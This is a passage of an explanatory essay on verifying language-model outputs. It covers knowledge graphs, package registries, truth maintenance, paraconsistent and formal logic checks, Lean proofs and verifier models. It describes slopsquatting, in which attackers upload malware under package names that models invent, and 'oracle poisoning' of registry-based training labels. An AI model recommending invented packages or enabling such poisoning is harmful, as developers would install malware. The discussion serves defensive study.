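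Knowledge graphs that people maintain also contain mistakes. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports "notable inconsistencies and inaccuracies" in triples from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, and warns that these can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. The researchers instead used YAGO, which enforces stricter rules, such as how many values a relation may have. YAGO covers less, because many specialised relations in Wikidata have too few entries to meet those rules. It can also still contain errors, since a wrong birth date can satisfy every rule.

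### What a missing entry means

When a claim is missing from a store, a checker can treat it as false or as unknown. Treating it as false requires the closed-world assumption, which is that the store lists every truth of the relevant kind. Under the open-world assumption, the store may be incomplete, so a missing claim may still be true.

The closed-world assumption treats any claim missing from a database as false. This works for an airline's table of today's flights, where a missing flight to Lisbon means there isn't one, but not for a list of rivers with their known tributaries, because somebody may have left out a stream. The Licensing Oracle blocks any claim missing from the graph but replies "I don't know" rather than calling the claim false.

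A checker that looks only for broken rules can miss invented terms. Tesseract Academy's *The open-world hole*, a self-published test, describes models that write data with terms that don't exist, such as "priceBracket" where the vocabulary has "priceRange". All 300 graphs with an invented term passed SHACL validation because no rule mentioned those terms. A closed-world check, which rejects any term missing from the official vocabulary, caught all 300 and raised no false alarms on clean data. SHACL also has a setting that rejects any property a rule doesn't list, so a developer can close the gap but must keep the list complete.

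Programs that search a graph for logical contradictions have a similar weakness. FIZ Karlsruhe's *Graph Metadata* gives an example of faulty data in which deleting two declarations makes the contradiction disappear. The data are still wrong, but the program has nothing left to compare and reports that they are consistent. The page advises testing the program by inserting a triple known to be wrong and confirming that the program catches it.

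### Package names

The closed-world assumption holds unusually well for software packages. Programmers install ready-made code by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package is available from PyPI only if PyPI lists it, so one lookup shows whether a name exists there.

Models still invent the names of software packages. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions were of packages that didn't exist at the time. Using the same questions in 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, so the gap between commercial and open models has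 closed. However, the best model of 2026 did no better than the best of 2024.

Churilov didn't test systems that can consult a registry before they answer. For those, a lookup could catch nearly all such inventions.

Even with a complete list, Churilov's own check at first counted some correct package names as inventions. Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one in the registry. A programmer writes "import yaml", for example, to use a package called PyYAML. Earlier versions of the study also used copies of the registries from 2025, which were out of date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction reduced the count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were import names that the check had failed to match to the registry name, and 51 referred to packages that already existed but were missing from the old copies.

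A package that exists may still be dangerous. Anyone with an email address can register one, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent, and upload malware under those names, a practice called slopsquatting. The lookup then finds the package, and the developer installs it. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

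This seldom happened in the period Churilov studied. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages carried malware, but Churilov didn't inspect most of them, and researchers also register names to protect them. Names that had become public by accident were no more likely to be registered than the rest, although the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

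The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. For 13 of these, npm had put a harmless placeholder under the name, so a simple lookup would show that the package exists. A developer can also check names against a list of known malicious packages, but new malware won't appear on it until someone finds it. Karbasi and colleagues' detector has the same limit, since it recognises only errors that someone has already labelled.

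Attackers can also corrupt training that relies on a registry. Spracklen and colleagues have proposed training models to invent fewer names by using the registry to label each name as valid or hallucinated. They note that an attacker who registers a hallucinated name before it is labeled would cause it to be labeled valid, which they call "oracle poisoning".

### When a stored fact changes

Most stores are less complete than a package registry, and their contents change. Deleting an outdated fact isn't enough if other entries depend on it. Suppose a travel assistant records that Ana lives in Toronto and infers that her flights should leave from there. If Ana moves to Vancouver and the assistant updates only her address, it will keep booking flights from the wrong city.

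Truth maintenance systems address this problem by recording the reasons for each stored conclusion. In Jon Doyle's 1979 version, the entry about Ana's flights would point to the entry about her address. When the address loses its support, the system also withdraws the conclusion about flights, unless another reason supports it.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 version of the truth maintenance system labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would support it. The system can then keep "Ana lives in Toronto" and "Ana lives in Vancouver" as alternatives and work out what follows from each, while recording that they can't both be true. Despite the name, both versions track only what follows from the premises, not what is true. If a premise is false, the system keeps the conclusions that depend on it until someone withdraws the premise.

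Several recent papers apply the idea to the memories of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps or conversations. *NeuSymMS* (2026) notes that current agents rarely use these older methods. According to *MemTX* (2026), existing memory systems settle conflicts by keeping the latest entry or by asking a language model to judge. Keeping the latest entry works when Ana moves, but it also lets a mistake overwrite a correct entry.

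In the older systems, the reasoning program reported which premises it had used, but nobody records these links in ordinary conversation. *PACMI* (2026) has a language model infer how new evidence bears on existing memories, within fixed rules. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) also uses a model, which extracts the reasons from dialogue while seeing only part of the memory store. If the model misses a link, the outdated conclusion stays in the store.

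Models do not yet reliably recognize and respond to new observations that implicitly make a memory outdated. For example, if Ana mentions her walk home along the Vancouver seawall, a stored record that she lives in another city may be out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models notice such changes, reject questions that assume the old situation and act on the new one. The best model scored 55.2% overall.

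### Stores that contradict themselves

A large store will probably contain contradictions that nobody has found. In classical logic, every statement follows from a single contradiction. Suppose a store contains both "the ticket is refundable" and "the ticket is not refundable". The first statement implies that the ticket is refundable or Montreal is in France, since an "or" statement needs only one true part. The second rules out the ticket being refundable, which leaves "Montreal is in France". A checker that accepted everything the store entails would therefore accept any claim.

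Cyc is a store of common-sense knowledge that Douglas Lenat and his colleagues began building by hand in 1984. It limits the effect of contradictions by dividing its contents into contexts called microtheories. Statements within a context should be consistent, but different contexts may contradict each other. One can contain the claim that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and another the claim that he never existed. A program reasoning within one context never combines the two. Somebody still has to set a conflict policy for choosing the right context for each question.

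A paraconsistent logic allows contradictory statements in the same store but changes the rules of inference so that a contradiction doesn't entail every statement. The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a well-known one in 1977 for computers that receive information from several sources. In his logic, each statement has one of four values, depending on whether the computer has been told that it is true, that it is false, both or neither.

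If the sources disagree about the refund, "the ticket is refundable" has the value "both". The statement "the ticket is refundable or Montreal is in France" still counts as true because of its first part. But the report that the ticket isn't refundable no longer rules out the first part, since there is also a report that it is. The last step of the argument therefore fails, and nothing follows about Montreal.

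Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a language model as the source of information for a related logic. They prompt the model three times to verify a statement and three times to refute it, and take the majority result for each prompt. The statement counts as true if the model can only verify it, false if it can only refute it, "both" if it does both, and "neither" if it does neither. For example, the model neither verified nor refuted that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because the answer depends on who counts as the discoverer.

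The program stores each verdict to keep it from changing during an argument. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound (it draws only valid conclusions) and complete (it can draw all of them) when it uses these verdicts. Validity concerns the steps from premises to conclusions, so the proof doesn't show that the model's verdicts are true.

The test used 400 answers to science questions and 400 to general ones, half of them wrong. The larger models gave a clear "true" or "false" for about 59% of the answers. On those, their average F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for science and 0.74 for general questions. The same models scored 0.63 and 0.66 when they had to label every answer true or false. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out the harder questions. The two-sided check also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times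 as long.

The larger models returned "both" for about 30% of the answers and "neither" for about 11%. These questions have settled answers, so real disagreement among sources can explain few of the contradictions. A likely cause is that a model inclined to agree will verify or refute the same statement, depending on which it is told to do.

The verdicts come from a model's memory, so this design isn't an external truth constraint. But a developer could apply the same two questions to an external store by searching it once for support and once for a conflicting entry. Allen and colleagues had not yet built the full reasoning system.

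### The Air Canada claims

If the airline's store had contained only its rule against late requests, the Licensing Oracle would have blocked all three of the chatbot's claims, because none of them would have been in the store. Moffatt would have received "I don't know" instead of bad advice. But he also would not have learned that the reduced fares exist, a true claim that the rule presupposes but does not state.

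This assumes that the extractor finds the claims. While explaining how to apply, the chatbot mentioned in passing customers who had "already travelled". An extractor that looks for plain statements might produce a triple for the 90-day limit and miss the claim about late requests. If the store contained a 90-day limit, the oracle would then release the whole answer, including the false part.

A four-valued check would distinguish between claims that the oracle treats alike. The table shows the check's results with the rule alone and after someone adds the chatbot's own script to the store as a source.

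| Claim | Rule only | Rule and chatbot script |
|---|---|---|
| Fare claim | Neither | Verified |
| After-travel claim | Refuted | Both |
| 90-day claim | Neither | Verified |

Given only the rule, the system could tell Moffatt that the airline refuses late requests and that the system has no information about a deadline. If the script is added, it supports the after-travel claim, but the rule conflicts with that claim. The logic keeps this conflict from affecting other claims, but the airline would still have to decide whether the web page overrides the script.

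The check does not flag the 90-day claim, because no other entry contradicts it. The claim's only support is the text that misled Moffatt. Separate contexts would at least show that the claim comes from the script. If the airline withdrew the script, a truth maintenance system would also withdraw the claim, provided someone had recorded its source.

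## Checking outputs with formal logic and proof

The Licensing Oracle can approve a comparison of two rivers' lengths only if the graph already contains it, whereas a logic solver could derive the comparison from the lengths. A solver takes rules and facts written in a formal language and determines whether a claim follows from them, contradicts them or does neither. Solvers can't process English, so in most recent systems a language model first translates the rules and the claim into that language.

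In *LINC*, a system from 2023, a language model translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language that can express "every" and "some", and a theorem prover does the deduction. *FoVer*, by Pei, Du and Jin, uses the same division of labor to check reasoning that a model has already written. Developers can also train a model on proofs from a reasoning program, an approach that Allen and colleagues list separately, but then the model does the deduction and can still make mistakes.

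### From sentences to a verdict

Two yes-or-no variables are enough to encode Air Canada's rule. "Travelled" means the customer has finished travelling at the time of the request, and "accepted" means the airline accepts the request. The arrow stands for "if … then" and ¬ for "not".

- Rule: travelled → ¬accepted
- Situation: travelled
- Claim: accepted

The solver looks for values that make all three lines true. The situation makes "travelled" true, so the rule makes "accepted" false, but the claim is true only if "accepted" is true. No values work, so the after-travel claim contradicts the rule.

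To find out whether a claim follows from the rules, the solver replaces the claim with its opposite and searches again. If no values work, the claim must be true whenever the rules and the situation are. If values exist for both the claim and its opposite, the rules don't determine whether the claim is true.

The 90-day claim needs another variable, the number of days since the airline issued the ticket. If a customer applies on day 100, before travelling, the claim implies that the airline will refuse. The solver finds values where the airline refuses and others where it accepts, so it correctly classifies the claim as open. But if the translator describes a customer who applies on day 100 after travelling, the refusal follows from the rule, because the airline refuses every request after travel. The deduction is correct, but a reader who saw only the verdict might take it as confirmation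 of a 90-day limit that the rule doesn't contain.

Neither variable can express the fare claim, so a careful translator would report that it cannot translate it.

The encoding also hides a difference in wording. The chatbot mentioned customers who had "already travelled", but the rule concerns completed travel. Someone who has flown out for a funeral but not yet flown home has already travelled but hasn't completed their travel. If the translator uses one variable for both, the solver will report that the airline must refuse this customer, although the rule doesn't apply to them.

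### Amazon's checks on business rules

Amazon sells a check of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, through Bedrock, its service for running language models. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The paper's opening example is a chatbot that helps an airline's customer service staff with refund policies and wrongly tells them a customer is eligible for a refund.

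A company supplies its policy document, which the system splits into passages. A language model translates each passage into variables and rules. The system then merges variables whose descriptions have similar vectors. This prevents duplicates, but it could also merge "already travelled" with "travel complete". As an optional review, staff can read the rules in simple templated English, correct them and run test cases that the solver generates.

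When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. A solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning, and by default the system continues only if all three agree. The system then compares the answer with the policy. In the table, M is the set of policy rules, P the premises, C the conclusion, and ⊨ means "entails".

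| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The rules exclude the situation |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The rules exclude the conclusion |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The conclusion must be true |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | The rules leave the conclusion open |

The system has separate results for translations that disagree, text that doesn't fit the policy's variables and text that is too long. It also tests for "Impossible" before "Valid", so if a policy contradicts itself, every answer gets "Impossible". If it tested for "Valid" first, every answer would count as valid, because a contradictory policy entails everything.

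An and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with a park's admission fees. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this isn't enough. Whether the reply is correct depends on how the visitor pays. With the usual 40% senior discount, admission costs $35.75, including a processing fee and tax. The park also sells credits, worth a dollar each, for 60 cents. Using them limits the discount to 25%, but 15 credits bring the total down to about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the reply valid. The solver returned "Satisfiable", with one scenario where the visitor gets in and one where they don't.

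This verdict is too lenient. In ordinary English, $35.40 is enough if any permitted way of paying makes it enough, so the chatbot's reply is false. The translation got "can" wrong by treating the use of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor rather than the visitor's choice, which changed the verdict from wrong to undecided. The system still withheld its approval, which is what matters for a guardrail.

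### What the accuracy figures measure

Amazon advertises "soundness" above 99%. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. On a benchmark of 1,689 statements, Amazon's system scored 99.4% but approved only 14.9% of the valid ones. The table compares this system with a single-translation version and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging the statements directly.

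| Method | Statements approved | Wrong approvals | Share of valid statements approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations must agree | 179 | 10 | 14.9% |
| Solver, one translation | 344 | 27 | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 435 | 35 | 35.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 55.0% |

These are the vendor's own figures, and nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a test of the service.

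Among approved statements, 5.6% are wrong for the strict version of the solver and 7.3% for Sonnet with extended thinking, a smaller gap than the headline result suggests. The solver lets through fewer errors largely because it approves so little. Compared with Sonnet, it avoids 39 wrong approvals but misses 453 right ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong approval does more than about 12 times as much harm as withholding a right answer. That may be true of medical eligibility rules, but an airline chatbot that failed to approve 85% of correct answers would send most customers to a human agent.

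The figures also roughly indicate how reliable the translations are. Barring bugs, a solver makes no deductive errors, so its wrong approvals must come from the translated policy, the translated statement or a mistake in the benchmark's labels. With one translation, 7.8% of approvals were wrong. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. This requirement doesn't catch errors when the models all misread a sentence in the same way.

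### Checking the translation

Programs can detect badly formed rules more easily than rules with the wrong meaning. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn instructions for AI agents into formal permissions. A parser checks the result for faulty syntax, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second language model then judges whether the permissions match the original instructions. If the first model translated Air Canada's rule as "travelled → accepted", the parser would not detect the error. Only the second model could, and it may misread the rule too.

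People need help to review the formal rules well. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied policies that control access to cloud data and services. Language models explained these policies fluently but could not reason about them precisely, even when the specification was the model's own explanation. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that works out which requests a policy allows and uses a language model only to simplify the description. In their user study, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%. An optional review like Amazon's may therefore miss a lot if staff just read the rules.

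*FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes replacing the judging model with a fixed procedure. A program derives the possible meanings of an English sentence from its grammar, and certifies a translation into formal logic only if the translation is logically equivalent to one of those meanings. Otherwise, it reports that it found no match, that the translation breaks the rules of the formal language, or that the check was inconclusive. The guarantee depends on each derived meaning being a legitimate reading of the sentence.

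Even then, a certified translation may not match what the writer meant. "Customers may change flights or cancel within 24 hours" could apply the time limit to both actions or only to cancelling. The program could certify either reading, but only the airline knows which it meant.

Translating a text into logic also means adding what the text leaves out, a problem that *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* addresses. When a customer writes "I got home yesterday", any human reader understands that the trip is over. A solver can't draw that conclusion unless somebody adds a rule that getting home ends the trip.

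*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) checks translations during training as well. It translates requirements for safety-critical systems into a logic that describes the order of events, and rewards the model when its translations pass verification. This can make valid translations more common, but the reward is only as reliable as the test of whether a translation preserves the requirement's meaning.

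### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics suits formal checking unusually well because mathematicians already work from explicit definitions and axioms. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. A complete proof cannot use the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap, or add its own axioms. The kernel is external to the language model and can reject an invalid proof without storing or looking up facts about the world. Rejection does not show that the theorem is false, since another proof may work.

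OpenAI has used this method most extensively. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. For the other 58%, readers have only the written argument and whatever checking OpenAI did.

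The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, hypotheses and a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean's kernel catches sign errors that break an argument, but the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs.

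Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and just one had a Lean proof. A Lean proof can't show whether a result is relevant or new.

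### Proving the wrong statement

A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the formal proof but still has to read the formal statement. This can save a lot of work. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that when OpenAI released ten earlier results in August 2026, a reader could check the twelve formal statements listed in its files instead of 249 pages. The files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI agent had compared the statements with the text.

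Reading a formal statement takes care, because familiar symbols can have unfamiliar meanings. In Lean, if a and b are natural numbers, a − b is 0 whenever b is larger than a, so 2 − 3 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative, although this is false for subtraction as most readers understand it.

The formal statement can also be right while the written proof is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least zero when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean check as confirming the original proof would have accepted a false factorisation.

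Bastounis and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the way models produce Lean proofs. The model revises its code until the kernel accepts it, and no step in this loop compares the code with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the kernel will reject any faithful translation, so the loop pushes the model towards a different proof.

They also found mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September 2026. It concerns "blow-up", in which a solution stops being smooth after a finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise and verify it. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function. The closest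 theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. In another step, the paper and the code use different methods and get different bounds.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, while OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The mismatch doesn't affect someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work, because Lean never checked that bound.

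Two mismatches in a very long proof are not enough to estimate how common mismatches are. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with satisfiability, this result concerns the worst case. It rules out a program that always translates faithfully, but a program could still translate most textbooks well.

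Peer review can add a second check. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the company Axiom publishes readable proofs together with Lean versions in peer-reviewed journals. Referees can then examine the text while Lean's kernel checks the code. Peer review is slow, however, and OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in a single day.

### Which subjects have enough rules

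Formal checking works best where written rules with precisely defined terms decide most questions. Examples include mathematics, cloud permissions, fare conditions, tax calculations and many software requirements. These rules may be long and hard to follow, but a solver can apply them without further judgment.

Other rules are too vague for a solver to check easily. *interwhen* (2026), in which language models write checking programs from policies, contrasts "always prefer option A by default" with "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". A developer could replace "as soon as possible" with "within 60 seconds", but the program would then enforce a limit that the policy doesn't contain.

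A translation must also include every relevant rule. If the translation of Air Canada's policy left out the exclusion for late requests, the after-travel claim would be open instead of contradicted. A system that blocks only contradictions would then release the claim. Amazon's system would not approve it, but would also withhold approval from any true answer that depended on a missing rule.

Logic can do little to check isolated facts, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, without a store of known facts. A solver can show that two different dates can't both be right, but it needs a record to show that both are wrong. In much of medicine and history, logic can check only part of a claim. For example, a solver can confirm that a dose is below a stored maximum, but it can't determine from a patient's description whether the drug is the right one.

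A legal dispute often involves both kinds of question. A solver could have caught the chatbot's false claim about late requests by checking it against one line of policy. To find negligent misrepresentation, Rivers also had to decide whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, and nobody has a complete set of rules for what is reasonable.

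## Verifier models that judge claims

Formal solvers need precisely defined rules, which most writing lacks. A verifier model takes a claim and some evidence in ordinary language and returns a judgement, so developers can use it on biographies, medical advice or news summaries without translating them into logic. But the verifier is usually a language model itself, and its judgements can be wrong.

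### From an answer to a score

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, so most designs judge it piece by piece. A language model first splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. A search program fetches evidence for every claim, and a second model labels the claim as supported, refuted or undecided. A program then combines the labels, usually into a figure called factual precision:

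P = S/T

An answer's precision is S/T, where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 15 of an answer's 20 claims, its precision is 75%.

Precision alone favours short answers, since a model that writes one true sentence scores 100%. Many evaluations therefore add a measure of recall, min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims in the answer and K is the number expected from a full answer. They report the harmonic mean of precision and recall, called F1@K. If K is 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75, and a single true sentence scores about 0.10.

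FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, popularized this approach for biographies. In 2024, SAFE extended it to other subjects and added steps that rewrite vague references, so that a claim about "he" names the person, and drop irrelevant claims. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could settle and checks them against web search results.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined how much VeriScore's results depend on each step. When they ran it twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. VeriScore sometimes extracted bare song titles as claims, and it counted near-duplicates separately, which raises the score of an answer that repeats a true statement.

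The choice of evidence mattered even more. When the same verifier checked the same biographies written by one model, web search results supported an average of 12.0 claims per biography, but the subject's Wikipedia article supported only 5.5. VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one, so a low score may mean that the answer is wrong or that the search found too little.

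Jia and colleagues check individual names, numbers and noun phrases rather than whole claims. Their method also removes the strongest piece of evidence and repeats the comparison. If the apparent support disappears, the match may have been a coincidence of wording. This step makes the check stricter, but it can also count against a true detail that only one passage mentions.

### How often verifiers agree with people

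Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well 13 verifiers could decide whether a document supported a statement, using examples from 14 existing benchmarks. The researchers first had to fix the human labels, because 117 of the 1,749 examples were labeled wrongly and 159 were ambiguous, about 16% in total. In one ambiguous case, matching the statement to the document required knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are names for the same football club.

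OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, was the best verifier on the corrected set. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two labels, was 88.7 out of 100. MiniCheck, a much smaller model built for this task, scored 81.2. On CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables and other complex material, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3.

Newer models may do better, but the test was easier than ordinary use. Seo and colleagues discarded about 42% of the original examples because a model labeled the statements ambiguous or unverifiable. One of these was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is. A verifier in a product has to handle such sentences or rely on another model to rewrite them.

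Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore by having two of the researchers label 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates held for all claims and VeriScore accepted 35 out of 100, about 34 of those 35 would really have support, and so would about 23 of the 65 it rejected. The true precision would then be 57% instead of 35%. The two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims that both had labelled, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as support.

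Verifiers do much worse without evidence. Allen and colleagues asked three smaller models to judge from memory whether answers were correct. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would score a macro F1 of about 0.50. The models averaged 0.56 on science questions and 0.57 on general ones.

*Verify with Caution* (2025) found that verifiers' errors in estimating accuracy vary from system to system, so a worse system may get the higher score. If a verifier affected every system equally, for example by undercounting each one's true claims by 20 points, the ranking would still be right and a developer could allow for the error.

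### Why many flags are false alarms

Even an accurate verifier can raise many false alarms if most claims are true. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a verifier catches 90% of the false claims but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 45 false claims and about 48 true ones, so about half of the claims it flags are true.

The same verifier looks much better when false claims are more common:

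| False claims per 1,000 | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Seo and colleagues balanced their test set so that about half the statements were supported. On such a set, a verifier that erred on 11% of both supported and unsupported statements, roughly o1's level, would be right in 89% of its flags. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false, about 30% of its flags would be right.

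How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged claims. If the system in the first example deletes them all, it loses about 48 true claims but reduces the share of false ones from 5% to about 0.6%. If a person reviews them instead, the 93 flags would take about six hours, compared with 67 hours for all 1,000 claims, based on the roughly four minutes per example that Seo and colleagues' annotators needed.

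Blocking whole answers withholds far more true claims. If the verifier's errors are independent, an answer with 20 true claims has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of avoiding any false flag, so the system would withhold nearly two-thirds of such answers.

### Errors that models share

This arithmetic assumes that a verifier is equally likely to catch any false claim. But a verifier that learned the same misconception as the model that wrote the answer will probably approve the resulting claim. Haque and colleagues warn that models checking one another can become an "echo chamber". Suppose the verifier shares the mistake behind 20 of the 50 false claims and approves all of them. If it catches 90% of the other 30, 23 false claims get through instead of five.

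In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

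Models from the same company shared more errors, and models with the same architecture did too in the larger collection. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer therefore can't assume that a strong verifier from another company will make independent mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using other models' answers as the answer key. The judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they had given the same answer. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had missed themselves.

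Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. They summarise the information in n judges' votes as an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For ten votes from small open models, ρ was 0.21, so the votes carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

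In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Two judges that each err on 8% of pairs will both err on 0.64% of them if their errors are independent, but on almost 5% at this correlation.

Combining strong and weak judges made their errors more independent and, in most comparisons, improved their verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six strong ones, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on this test and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set of pairs about safety. A vote among only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was less accurate than the mixed group on the safety pairs, at 68.0%, but more accurate on the first test, at 93.3%.

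*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models grading work against a rubric repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, a specialised "decision model". The researchers could not determine whether the cause was shared training, literal reading of the rubric or disagreement among the people whose grades set the standard.

These correlations come from multiple-choice answers, preferences and rubric grades, so they may overstate the problem for verifiers that read evidence. A retrieved record gives the verifier information that the generator may have lacked. The record helps less if it contains the same misconception or if both models misread it in the same way.

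### Models that check their own answers

When a model reviews its own answer, the generator and the verifier have the same parameters, so they are especially likely to share errors. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review and revise its solutions to school mathematics problems, without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Accuracy rose when the researchers used the answer key to decide which solutions the model should revise.

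The base rate partly explains the loss. If a model is right 95% of the time, a review that corrects 30% of its errors adds 1.5 points to its accuracy. If the review also makes 3% of the right answers wrong, it subtracts almost 2.9 points. A review is more likely to help when the first answers are poor or when the model is much better at spotting errors than at avoiding them.

A model told to look for mistakes may find some that aren't there. Allen and colleagues' models, for instance, often refuted answers they had also verified.

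More recent models often check and revise their work while reasoning. They can check a calculation by repeating the steps or trying another method. Developers also train many reasoning models on problems with known answers, so the models' ability to revise partly depends on external checks during training. Neither this rechecking nor this training helps with a fact the model never learned.

Haque and colleagues' system checks its own first answer to decide whether to search. It splits the answer into claims and scores them without consulting outside sources. This saves time on easy questions, but a false claim that the model scores with high confidence will never reach the search stage.

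### Verifiers as a training reward

Developers can also use a verifier during training. The model writes several answers to each question, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods instead train on answers scored in advance. Either way, the model doesn't need a verifier when it later answers users. In effect, the verifier supplies the labelled errors that Karbasi and colleagues' theorem requires, though some of its labels are wrong.

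The details of the score determine what the model learns. One method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). In its released settings, the reward for an answer in the right format is:

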